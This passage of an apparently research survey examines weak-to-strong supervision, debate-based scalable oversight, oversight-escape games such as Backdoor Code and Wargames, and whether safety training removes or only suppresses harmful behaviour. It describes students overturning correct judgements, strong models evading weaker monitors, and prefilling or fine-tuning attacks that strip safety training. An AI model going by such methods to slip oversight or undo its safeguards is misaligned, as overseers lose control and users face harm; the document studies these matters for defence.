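Developers usually train for several goals at once, and these can conflict. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, studied which correct judgments a student loses when it must also satisfy another goal. In their main experiments, a small model taught a larger one to prefer harmless responses, using 4,000 labelled pairs. They then trained another copy of the larger model on the same labels with a conflicting goal. In one version, the training rewarded the student for strengthening any preference it already had for a harmful response. In a more realistic version, the student also learned from 4,000 pairs that favoured helpful responses.

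The researchers counted the test pairs that the student judged correctly without the conflict but incorrectly with it. The deception score is the share of these pairs for which the strong ceiling gave the correct choice a probability of at least 0.75 and the supervisor did not. If there are 100 such pairs and 40 meet both conditions, the score is 0.4.

With GPT-2 and OPT models as reward models, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were above 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. Scores rose as the capability gap between student and supervisor grew. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained models, including Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, to prefer certain responses directly. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost.

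Yang and colleagues tried training only on correct labels that the supervisor was confident about, but this did not solve the problem. Bootstrapping through one intermediate model between the weak model and Mistral-7B worked better. It produced consistently lower deception scores than direct supervision and improved accuracy, but the deception scores were still considerable.

"Deceive" is not a fair word for what these experiments measured, because it suggests that the student recognises what its supervisor doesn't know and exploits it, which Yang and colleagues did not test directly. A simpler explanation is that weak labels are least reliable where the supervisor lacks knowledge, so the student's correct judgments there are the easiest for another goal to overturn. In their example about stealing electricity, the supervisor gave the harmless response a probability of 0.43, while the strong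 ceiling, a separate copy of the student model trained on correct labels, gave it 0.99. The student trained on weak labels gave it only 0.53, and adding the helpfulness goal reduced this to 0.30. The knowledge in the score's definition is the strong ceiling's, whereas the student was nearly undecided before the helpfulness goal was added.

The same explanation could account for why the confidence filter failed. A student that sees only the cases its supervisor finds easy gets no direct training on the harder ones, so its judgments on those may remain easy to overturn. Yang and colleagues argue that stronger students are also more inclined to deceive. Their evidence is that for one supervisor, GPT-2-XL, the scores grew faster than the share of test pairs in the region. But that comparison doesn't account for how firmly the student held its judgments. They acknowledge that in a similar measurement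 without a conflicting goal, they cannot separate active deception from the effect of wrong labels.

Researchers could test for deception by comparing cases where the student is equally confident and only the supervisor's knowledge differs. If the losses were still concentrated where the supervisor lacked knowledge, the case for deception would be stronger. The pattern is a practical problem even without deception, because supervisors are least likely to notice a student's errors in the areas they know least about.

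## The case for making the supervisor stronger

If students inherit their supervisor's systematic errors, developers can try to keep those errors out of the labels by helping the supervisor produce good ones, rather than hoping that a strong model will generalise well from poor ones. Researchers call this scalable oversight. The best-studied kind of help is debate, in which two strong models argue and a weaker judge decides. A judge who could not find a flaw in one model's argument alone may still recognise it when the other, equally capable model points it out.

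### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models against each other in a zero-sum game. Both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judges which model said the most true and useful things. After training, developers can use the models' answers without running the debates.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one debater, Alice, claims seven. The judge cannot count primes but can add and can check whether a single number is prime. At each step, Alice must give a count for each half of the range, and her opponent Bob says which half is wrong.

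| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. She could not have avoided this, because a false total always requires a false count for at least one half. A range of a million numbers would take only about 20 halvings.

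Complexity theory describes how much the judge gains. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that someone can check in polynomial time, so a judge who reads a single written proof can settle only problems in NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues show that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge $H$ for whom perfectly played debates give the right answer. The proof uses a textbook result, that the answer to any such question $q$ is "yes" exactly when

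$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she can respond, and so on until the judge agrees with her. This is the definition of a winning strategy for Alice.

Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. For real models and human judges, debate depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to experiment. In their own experiment, two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing single pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike debaters who use language, however, these agents could not present false evidence.

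### Debaters with limited computing power

The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. For numbers up to $2^n$, the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is infeasible for $n = 200$. A liar could then win because the honest debater lacks the computing power to find the error.

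*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest model can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning has $T$ steps, the debaters' work grows roughly as $T \log T$, while the number of human judgements does not depend on $T$.

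People often disagree, so a second version works with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study as badly designed. She must estimate the share of human raters who would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the developers ask raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. The number of ratings grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly the final conclusion depends on small changes in the raters' probabilities. If $K$ does not grow with the length of the reasoning, neither does the number of ratings. Even then, the number can be large. With the constants in the published protocol, $K = 1$ would require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, so any practical version would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

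Doubly efficient debate also requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Such an argument may exist for a question about a legal contract, but may not for a model's conclusion based on patterns in millions of documents. The theorem treats the raters' judgement as the truth, so it offers no protection if most raters make the same mistake. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly efficient protocols with a single model and no opponent.

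### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. It would take less if Alice divided her claim into a few subclaims and the debate pursued only one of them. But Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw nobody can locate.

Suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows both of them that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and that would take far too long. If he guesses wrong, he loses the debate even though he was right that the number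 is not prime.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses them if she is wrong. At the end, a human judges a small subclaim directly.

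If exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the overall claim is false. Suppose Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 points if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

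A dishonest Bob could give the same reply to an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still give each a 90% probability of being true and insist that one of them is false. Alice can then gain only 0.1 points by correcting him, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. When ten subclaims must all be true, $\rho$ is 10.

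Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. That conclusion would be false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. If Bob is certain that the conclusion is false, he must therefore be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some favourable study, and Alice can expose that error.

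The main theorem guarantees a minimum average reward, against any Bob, to an honest Alice who has a stable argument and correct answers to all its subclaims. It also shows that for every dishonest Alice, even one with an unstable argument, some Bob can keep her average reward low using not much more computing power than she does. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, but it does not reward obfuscated ones. An early preprint contained an error in the definition of stability, which members of the enlarged team later found and fixed.

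This training requires many debates and a lot of computation. The guaranteed reward shrinks as $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the debate moves from a claim to a subclaim. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, training needs on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal. Bob's computation also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per step, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not how training would find one. The guarantee is also only average-case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, which are often unstable, and debate for claims that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

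### Experiments with human and model judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024, which found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors in consultancy because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

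MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a 2024 study by Khan and co-workers in which debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and human judges' from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but not when consultants were trained.

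However, Parrish and co-workers had earlier found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a story. Michael and co-workers found a benefit on questions from the same collection, and attributed the difference to three changes: their debates lasted until the judge was satisfied, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story at all. Debate therefore seems to help most when the debaters know something that the judge does not. These experiments are a reasonable simulation of supervising a model that has read more than its supervisor, but a worse one of supervising a model that reasons better, because the debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story.

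The most recent results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is statistically significant, but they were still wrong on more than two in five questions. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is no evidence that the benefit transfers, although the paper presents it as such. The weaker AI judges did not correct their judgements at all. If this holds more widely, experiments that use small models in place of people may underestimate how much debate can help human supervisors, and developers who replace human judges with cheap models may lose the benefit.

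AI judges can still gain from debate during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that a weaker judge gives better reward labels with debate than with consultancy or when judging the answer alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests how many debate turns are worthwhile in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge stayed more reliable when a second debater could respond to the first debater's answer, and more reliable still when the first could reply. The trained model's accuracy also improved with each added turn. In preliminary tests with an ordinary judge, the first debater's reply made no difference because the judge was already reliable without it.

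### Overseeing in several steps

These experiments don't show how well oversight will work as the gap in ability widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate this using Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer, the Guard, and a stronger model that tries to escape oversight, the Houdini. Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale, where a 400-point lead gives ten-to-one odds of winning. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini therefore wins one game in eleven.

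A model's rating in a particular game also depends on its general ability, which the researchers measure by its score in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences. They assume that the game rating is flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and flattens again once the model plays as well as possible.

They fitted such lines for four games and calculated how often the best series of oversight steps would succeed against a Houdini whose general ability was 400 points above the first Guard's.

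| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's estimated 51.7% looks far better than the results for the other games, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, on a test of common misconceptions, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models gained more as attackers than as Guards, mainly because more of their malicious programs worked; the changes were no harder to spot.

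Nested oversight applies bootstrapping to these games. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step must succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Suppose ratings in a game rise point for point with general ability, Guards have an 800-point advantage over equally able Houdinis, and the final Houdini is 1,200 points above the first Guard in general ability. With a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind in the game and succeeds 9% of the time. With three steps, each Guard is 400 points ahead, and all three succeed 75% of the time. Seven steps give the highest overall probability, 83%. Beyond seven, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps in ability.

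If Guards have no advantage over equally able Houdinis, adding steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. With a gap of 400 points, for example, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding tasks in which overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, so they calculated the success rates for several steps by assuming the steps are independent. A hidden flaw that survives one step could make the next overseer untrustworthy too. The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Models that learned during training to evade oversight could be much harder to catch.

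### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication people and AI systems need to agree on what is desirable, even if all of them are honest and cooperative. There are $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ tasks. Each task has up to $D$ possible states, and the agents start with different beliefs about which state is the true one. They must bring their estimates of a task's value to within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with a total failure probability of at most $\delta$. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power need at most about

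$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, leaving out constants. The $D$ in the first term is the cost of starting with different beliefs. Aaronson had shown that two agents who start with the same beliefs can agree after a number of messages that does not depend on $D$ at all. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a task, $D$ is $2^{100}$, and the guarantee is useless in practice.

Nayebi also claims a lower bound. For some problems with $M$ tasks and $N$ agents, any method must exchange at least about $MN^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Growth in proportion to $M$ is plausible when the tasks have nothing in common, as in Nayebi's construction, but the square on $N$ is a mistake. In the construction, each agent holds a secret number and all must agree on the sum. The proof adds up the communication that every pair of agents needs, but one message can serve many pairs. If 99 of 100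 agents send their numbers to the last, who sends back the total, 198 messages are enough, although there are 4,950 pairs. For this construction, the number of bits needed grows only slightly faster than the number of agents.

The lower bound does not contain $D$, so it leaves open whether a better method could avoid the enormous first term. Nayebi proves that agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still reach agreement, but the upper bound on the time, which is again for one method, grows exponentially with the number of states, tasks and agents. The analysis gives developers a reason to look for a few objectives that cover many tasks, but it does not prove that alignment is impossible with many objectives.

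### Debate as a source of weak labels

Debate can supply the labels for weak-to-strong training, so developers can improve supervision while still hoping that the strong model will generalise beyond it. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an early design in which one model argues that an answer to a science question is correct and another argues that it is wrong. The weak supervisor reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong student trains on these labels.

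Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use debate one stage earlier, to train the weak model. Strong models debate the weak model's training examples, and the weak model is given their arguments alongside each example. It therefore learns to extract reliable information from untrusted models. The arguments are long and hard for a small model to use, so the researchers combine several weak models, whose joint labels are more robust. They report better results on the language tasks from OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

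The strong model can also help the weak model without arguing. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025), the strong model writes a small decision tree for each example, and the weak model picks the informative parts of the tree and makes the final decision. Tests on six preference datasets support this method.

Such help should benefit the student most when it removes systematic errors, such as mislabelling every sarcastic film review, which a debater could correct by quoting the sarcastic phrase and explaining it. But if debaters find an argument that reliably misleads the judge, debate adds a new systematic error, which the student can also learn. Overall label accuracy does not distinguish these cases, so experiments should also report whether the errors that remain after a debate follow a pattern.

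The time people have for judging debates also limits the combination. Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict human verdicts, so that people need to judge only a few debates. Debaters could then overoptimise this proxy, just as a single model can.

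## Does training remove harmful behaviour or make it rarer?

Better supervision improves the labels, but training on them may still leave unwanted behaviour in the model. The mixture theorem about prompting assumes that a badly behaved part of the model survives alignment, so it would not apply if training could delete that part. If training only makes the bad behaviour rarer, a low failure rate on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can make the model do.

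Training never brings a text's probability to exactly zero, so a practical test of removal is how much training it takes to bring the behaviour back. If a model that has lost some knowledge needs as much data to relearn it as a model that never had it, the knowledge is gone for practical purposes. If a handful of examples or training on an unrelated subject restores the knowledge, it must have still been in the weights, because that training could not have taught it.

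### Safety training and the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how the effect of safety training varies over the course of a response. They collected harmful answers to 330 requests and compared the next-token predictions of aligned and base models at each position in those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later, as measured by KL divergence. Once a harmful answer has begun, these aligned models continue it much as their base models would.

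Training can make a whole answer rare by changing only its opening, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training cuts the probability of the first token from 0.5 to 0.0005, the answer becomes a thousand times rarer even if nothing else changes. The chat version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests tested. When Qi and colleagues made the *base* model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without further training, because pretraining had already taught the model how such sentences continue. Ordinary safety training rarely corrects the later tokens of a harmful answer, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes the continuations that the reward would penalise.

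This protection was easy to undo. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, which used each example about four times. So few examples could hardly have taught the model to answer hundreds of varied requests, and it must already have had most of the ability.

Qi and colleagues then tried to make the training affect more than the first few tokens of a response. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 artificial examples in which a response begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. In half of the cases, the switch comes after 1 to 100 tokens. The table shows how often attacks on the 330 requests succeeded.

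| Attack | Original chat model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Response already begins with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response already begins with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for adversarial text | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained about as useful as before. The improvement was largest against the attack that the new examples resembled, while the automated search still succeeded on almost one request in five. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still worked, though often less completely. Deeper training therefore makes harmful text less likely at more points in a response, but does not remove the model's ability to produce it.

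Later work has extended the effect further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages, which raised its measure of unsafe-token suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful response gets longer, though they are clear only at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A developer could use that signal to stop a response midway. But a model that recognises a harmful answer can still write it, so neither result is evidence that training removes the harmful behaviour.

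### Drift back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a theory of why further training undoes alignment so easily. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A text with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so predicting text well is the same as storing it in few bits. Suppose the pretraining data are $k$ times as large as the alignment data. Ji and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how probability is spread over the data, that adding a small third dataset changes the model's compression of the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. They compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak one joined to it end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further.

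A simpler calculation shows where such a ratio can come from. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the average numbers of bits for a pretraining text and an alignment text. Training on both together minimises $kL_1 + L_2$. At the minimum, a small change in the weights leaves this sum unchanged to a first approximation, so

$$\Delta L_2 \approx -k\, \Delta L_1.$$

If $k$ is 1,000, a change that adds one bit to each alignment text saves only a thousandth of a bit on each pretraining text. (In Ji and colleagues' theorem, both datasets compress worse, but the ratio is of the same order.) Further training can therefore badly damage alignment while the model's general abilities seem untouched.

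Both arguments are about a model that learns from all its data at once. In practice, developers train on the alignment data last, and recent training can affect a model much more than its share of the data would suggest. Otherwise alignment would hardly work. The ratio is therefore a reason to expect fragility, but not a way to predict how quickly a real model will change.

Ji and colleagues call the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour elasticity. To test it, they saved models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the responses of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the responses of later ones. The first method gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were smaller than 0.001. The earlier versions' responses may also be easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the models had no tendency to return to pretraining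 behaviour.

In another experiment, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first but less safe by the end. Their safety fell steeply and then levelled off, and the initial fall was faster in models that were larger or had more pretraining. However, unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the fall is not necessarily a return to pretrained behaviour.

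Fine-tuning on harmless data is a cleaner test. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat model to summarise conversations, its harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Gemma's rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so harmless data doesn't always have this effect. Penalising changes to the first five tokens of each response kept Llama's rate at 3.2%. The same penalty kept it at 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this penalty, but nobody can impose it on people who have downloaded the weights.

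### Preference training that backfires

Training can also accidentally make harmful behaviour more common. DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, widens the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The gap can widen even as both probabilities fall, which makes other responses more likely, possibly including harmful ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and derives when it happens.

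A network scores each possible token by multiplying the token's own vector $W$ with a vector for its current internal state. Suppose both responses are single tokens, with vectors $W_+$ for the preferred one and $W_-$ for the rejected one. Training pushes the internal state in the direction $W_+ - W_-$. Razin and colleagues prove that the push on the preferred token's log probability is more strongly downward the larger the value of

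$$\langle W_+, W_- \rangle + \sum_{z} \pi(z)\, \langle W_z,\; W_+ - W_- \rangle,$$

where the sum covers all other tokens $z$. The sum is large if other likely tokens lie in the direction of the push, and the term before it is large if the two responses have similar vectors.

Suppose that each token's vector is a single number for how negative the word is: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". A model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" moves away from negative words. Each unit of movement lowers the score of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the scores start at 1 for "Never", 3 for "No" and 0 for "Yes", the probability of "No" is 0.84 and that of "Yes" is 0.04. After two units of movement, "No" has fallen to 0.27 and "Yes" has risen to 0.73. Training has still achieved its objective, because the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never" has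 grown from 2 to 4.

The same thing happened in a real model, OLMo-1B. When Razin and colleagues trained it on this preference, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. With other word pairs, the probability often shifted to another spelling of the preferred answer, which is harmless.

For longer responses, let $a$ and $b$ be the sums of the network's internal states over the preferred and the rejected response. The theory predicts more displacement when the score $\langle a, b\rangle - \|a\|^2$ is larger. It treats the internal states as freely adjustable, which they are not in a real network. But when the researchers trained models on groups of preference pairs with different scores, the score ranked the groups perfectly by how much probability their preferred responses lost.

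Razin and colleagues then used DPO to teach two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts, training each on pairs of its own responses. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. As in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, comparing refusals only with each other doesn't determine how they rank against answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Better data can therefore avoid displacement. Displacement was so damaging here because the models could still produce harmful answers, which could gain the probability that the refusals lost.

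### Knowledge the model never acquired

A developer can also keep harmful material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology topics that could be misused, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter used keywords to reject 8.42% of pretraining documents. The resulting model did no better than chance on questions about these topics when it could not see a list of possible answers, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

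Researchers compared filtering forbidden topics out of the pretraining data with circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and scrambles a network's internal states when it processes harmful text. They then fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to those topics. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of the topics did not change. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models lacked it.

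The filtered models were also substantially resistant to fine-tuning on the forbidden topics, through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the full fine-tuning run took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports similarly selective results for protein models. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models, especially the larger ones, worse at viral proteins but not at others.

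One practical weakness of filtering is that harmful text is hard to identify. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The paper proposes confining the unwanted knowledge to chosen parameters during training and then deleting those parameters, which tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. Earlier work on this approach succeeded even when only half of the harmful examples had been identified.

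The other weakness of filtering training data is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information in the prompt.

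### The price of relearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. One of the best known is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the network's internal states for a chosen subject towards a random direction. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared RMU with filtering the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing a filter that removed individual medical words took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing a filter that removed whole documents took only 1.5 times as many, perhaps because documents that pass the filter still contain some medicine.

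In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead suppress knowledge during training. They filter out medical documents, then take one training step in reverse for every 50 ordinary steps, adjusting the weights to make some of the removed documents less predictable. They then count how many tokens of medical research text the model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. A positive change in loss means worse performance than the unfiltered model.

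| Method | Change in general loss | Change in loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Relearning took about 20 times as much training after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone, and suppression did less damage to knowledge of biology than RMU or token filtering. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest models. But the two million tokens needed for relearning are still only about 0.01% of the text used for pretraining, and this share was no higher for the largest models than for the smallest.

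These figures probably understate how hard it is to recover medical knowledge, because a model can get better at predicting research papers by picking up their style without learning many facts. After Glarou and Jaggi extended the fine-tuning to 0.08% of pretraining, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions. Differences in what the studies measured may also explain why 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning undid the effect of filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's models, while hundreds of millions failed to undo it in those of O'Brien and colleagues.

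### Theorems and deployed systems

The mixture theorem bounds the length of a prompt that brings bad behaviour back, but not the effort needed to find it. That effort matters most when people can use a model only through its developer's website or software. The developer can then add filters, watch for repeated attempts and block users, none of which the theorem covers. If a model's weights are public, an attacker can retrain the model instead of searching for a prompt. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

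In the older chat models that Qi and colleagues attacked, successful prompts were common enough for an automated search to find, as the theorem suggests. This is weak evidence about the leading commercial systems, which are far larger and have additional safeguards. Dutt and colleagues tested some larger models and found that letting a filter choose among up to 64 replies reduced harmful responses but did not eliminate them. In a model with 120 billion parameters, for example, the rate fell from 24% to 9%. They identified harm by keywords, so some of that 9% may be safe answers.

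The evidence for removal and the evidence for the mixture theorem also concern different things. Filtering works best for specialised facts in recognisable documents. Wolf and colleagues tested their theorem on political opinions and on traits such as agreeableness, which need no specialised facts. A model can insult or deceive people using ordinary words and common knowledge, and no filter could remove all of these without making the model useless. A developer might therefore remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress a tendency to lie.

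To show convincingly that a method removes a behaviour, a developer would start with a large model that clearly shows the behaviour and a second model trained without the relevant material. The developer would apply the method to the first model, and outside testers would then search for prompts that bring the behaviour back, within stated limits on time and computing power. They would also fine-tune the model on unrelated text, and then on the behaviour itself. The method would pass if the search failed, the unrelated text restored nothing, and relearning the behaviour took at least as much training as teaching it to the second model. If a method passed for a trait such as dishonesty, the premise of the mixture theorem would not hold for that trait. If the behaviour returned after unrelated training, as the forbidden knowledge did after circuit breaking, the method would only have suppressed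 it.

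## Do strong models hold knowledge that weak labels can reach?

Weak supervision depends on knowledge that survives in a model's weights, though the same persistence is a problem for a developer who wants to remove that knowledge. Elicitation can fail if pretraining never supplied the knowledge, if the supervisor and the student make the same mistakes, or if the student's outputs don't reflect its knowledge.

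### What pretraining has to supply

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) gives a theorem about what happens with and without pretraining. In the task it studies, the right answer depends only on an input's position along one direction, $v_*$, in $d$-dimensional space. The student is also a direction, and it learns by turning towards $v_*$. Pretraining finds the direction along which unlabelled inputs vary most, which helps if that direction is close to $v_*$.

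Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction. In 10,000 dimensions, that direction is typically about 89.4° from $v_*$, so it contains almost no information about the task. For hard tasks, where the answer has no simple linear or quadratic trend, the student learns practically nothing from a number of examples proportional to the dimension $d$, even if every label is correct.

With good pretraining, the student starts in a region around $v_*$ where its correlation with $v_*$ is at least $\tau$. Yao and colleagues prove that it very probably stays there while it trains on weak labels. In high dimensions, its expected squared distance from $v_*$ is at most

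$$a\,(2-2\tau) + (1-a)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right).$$

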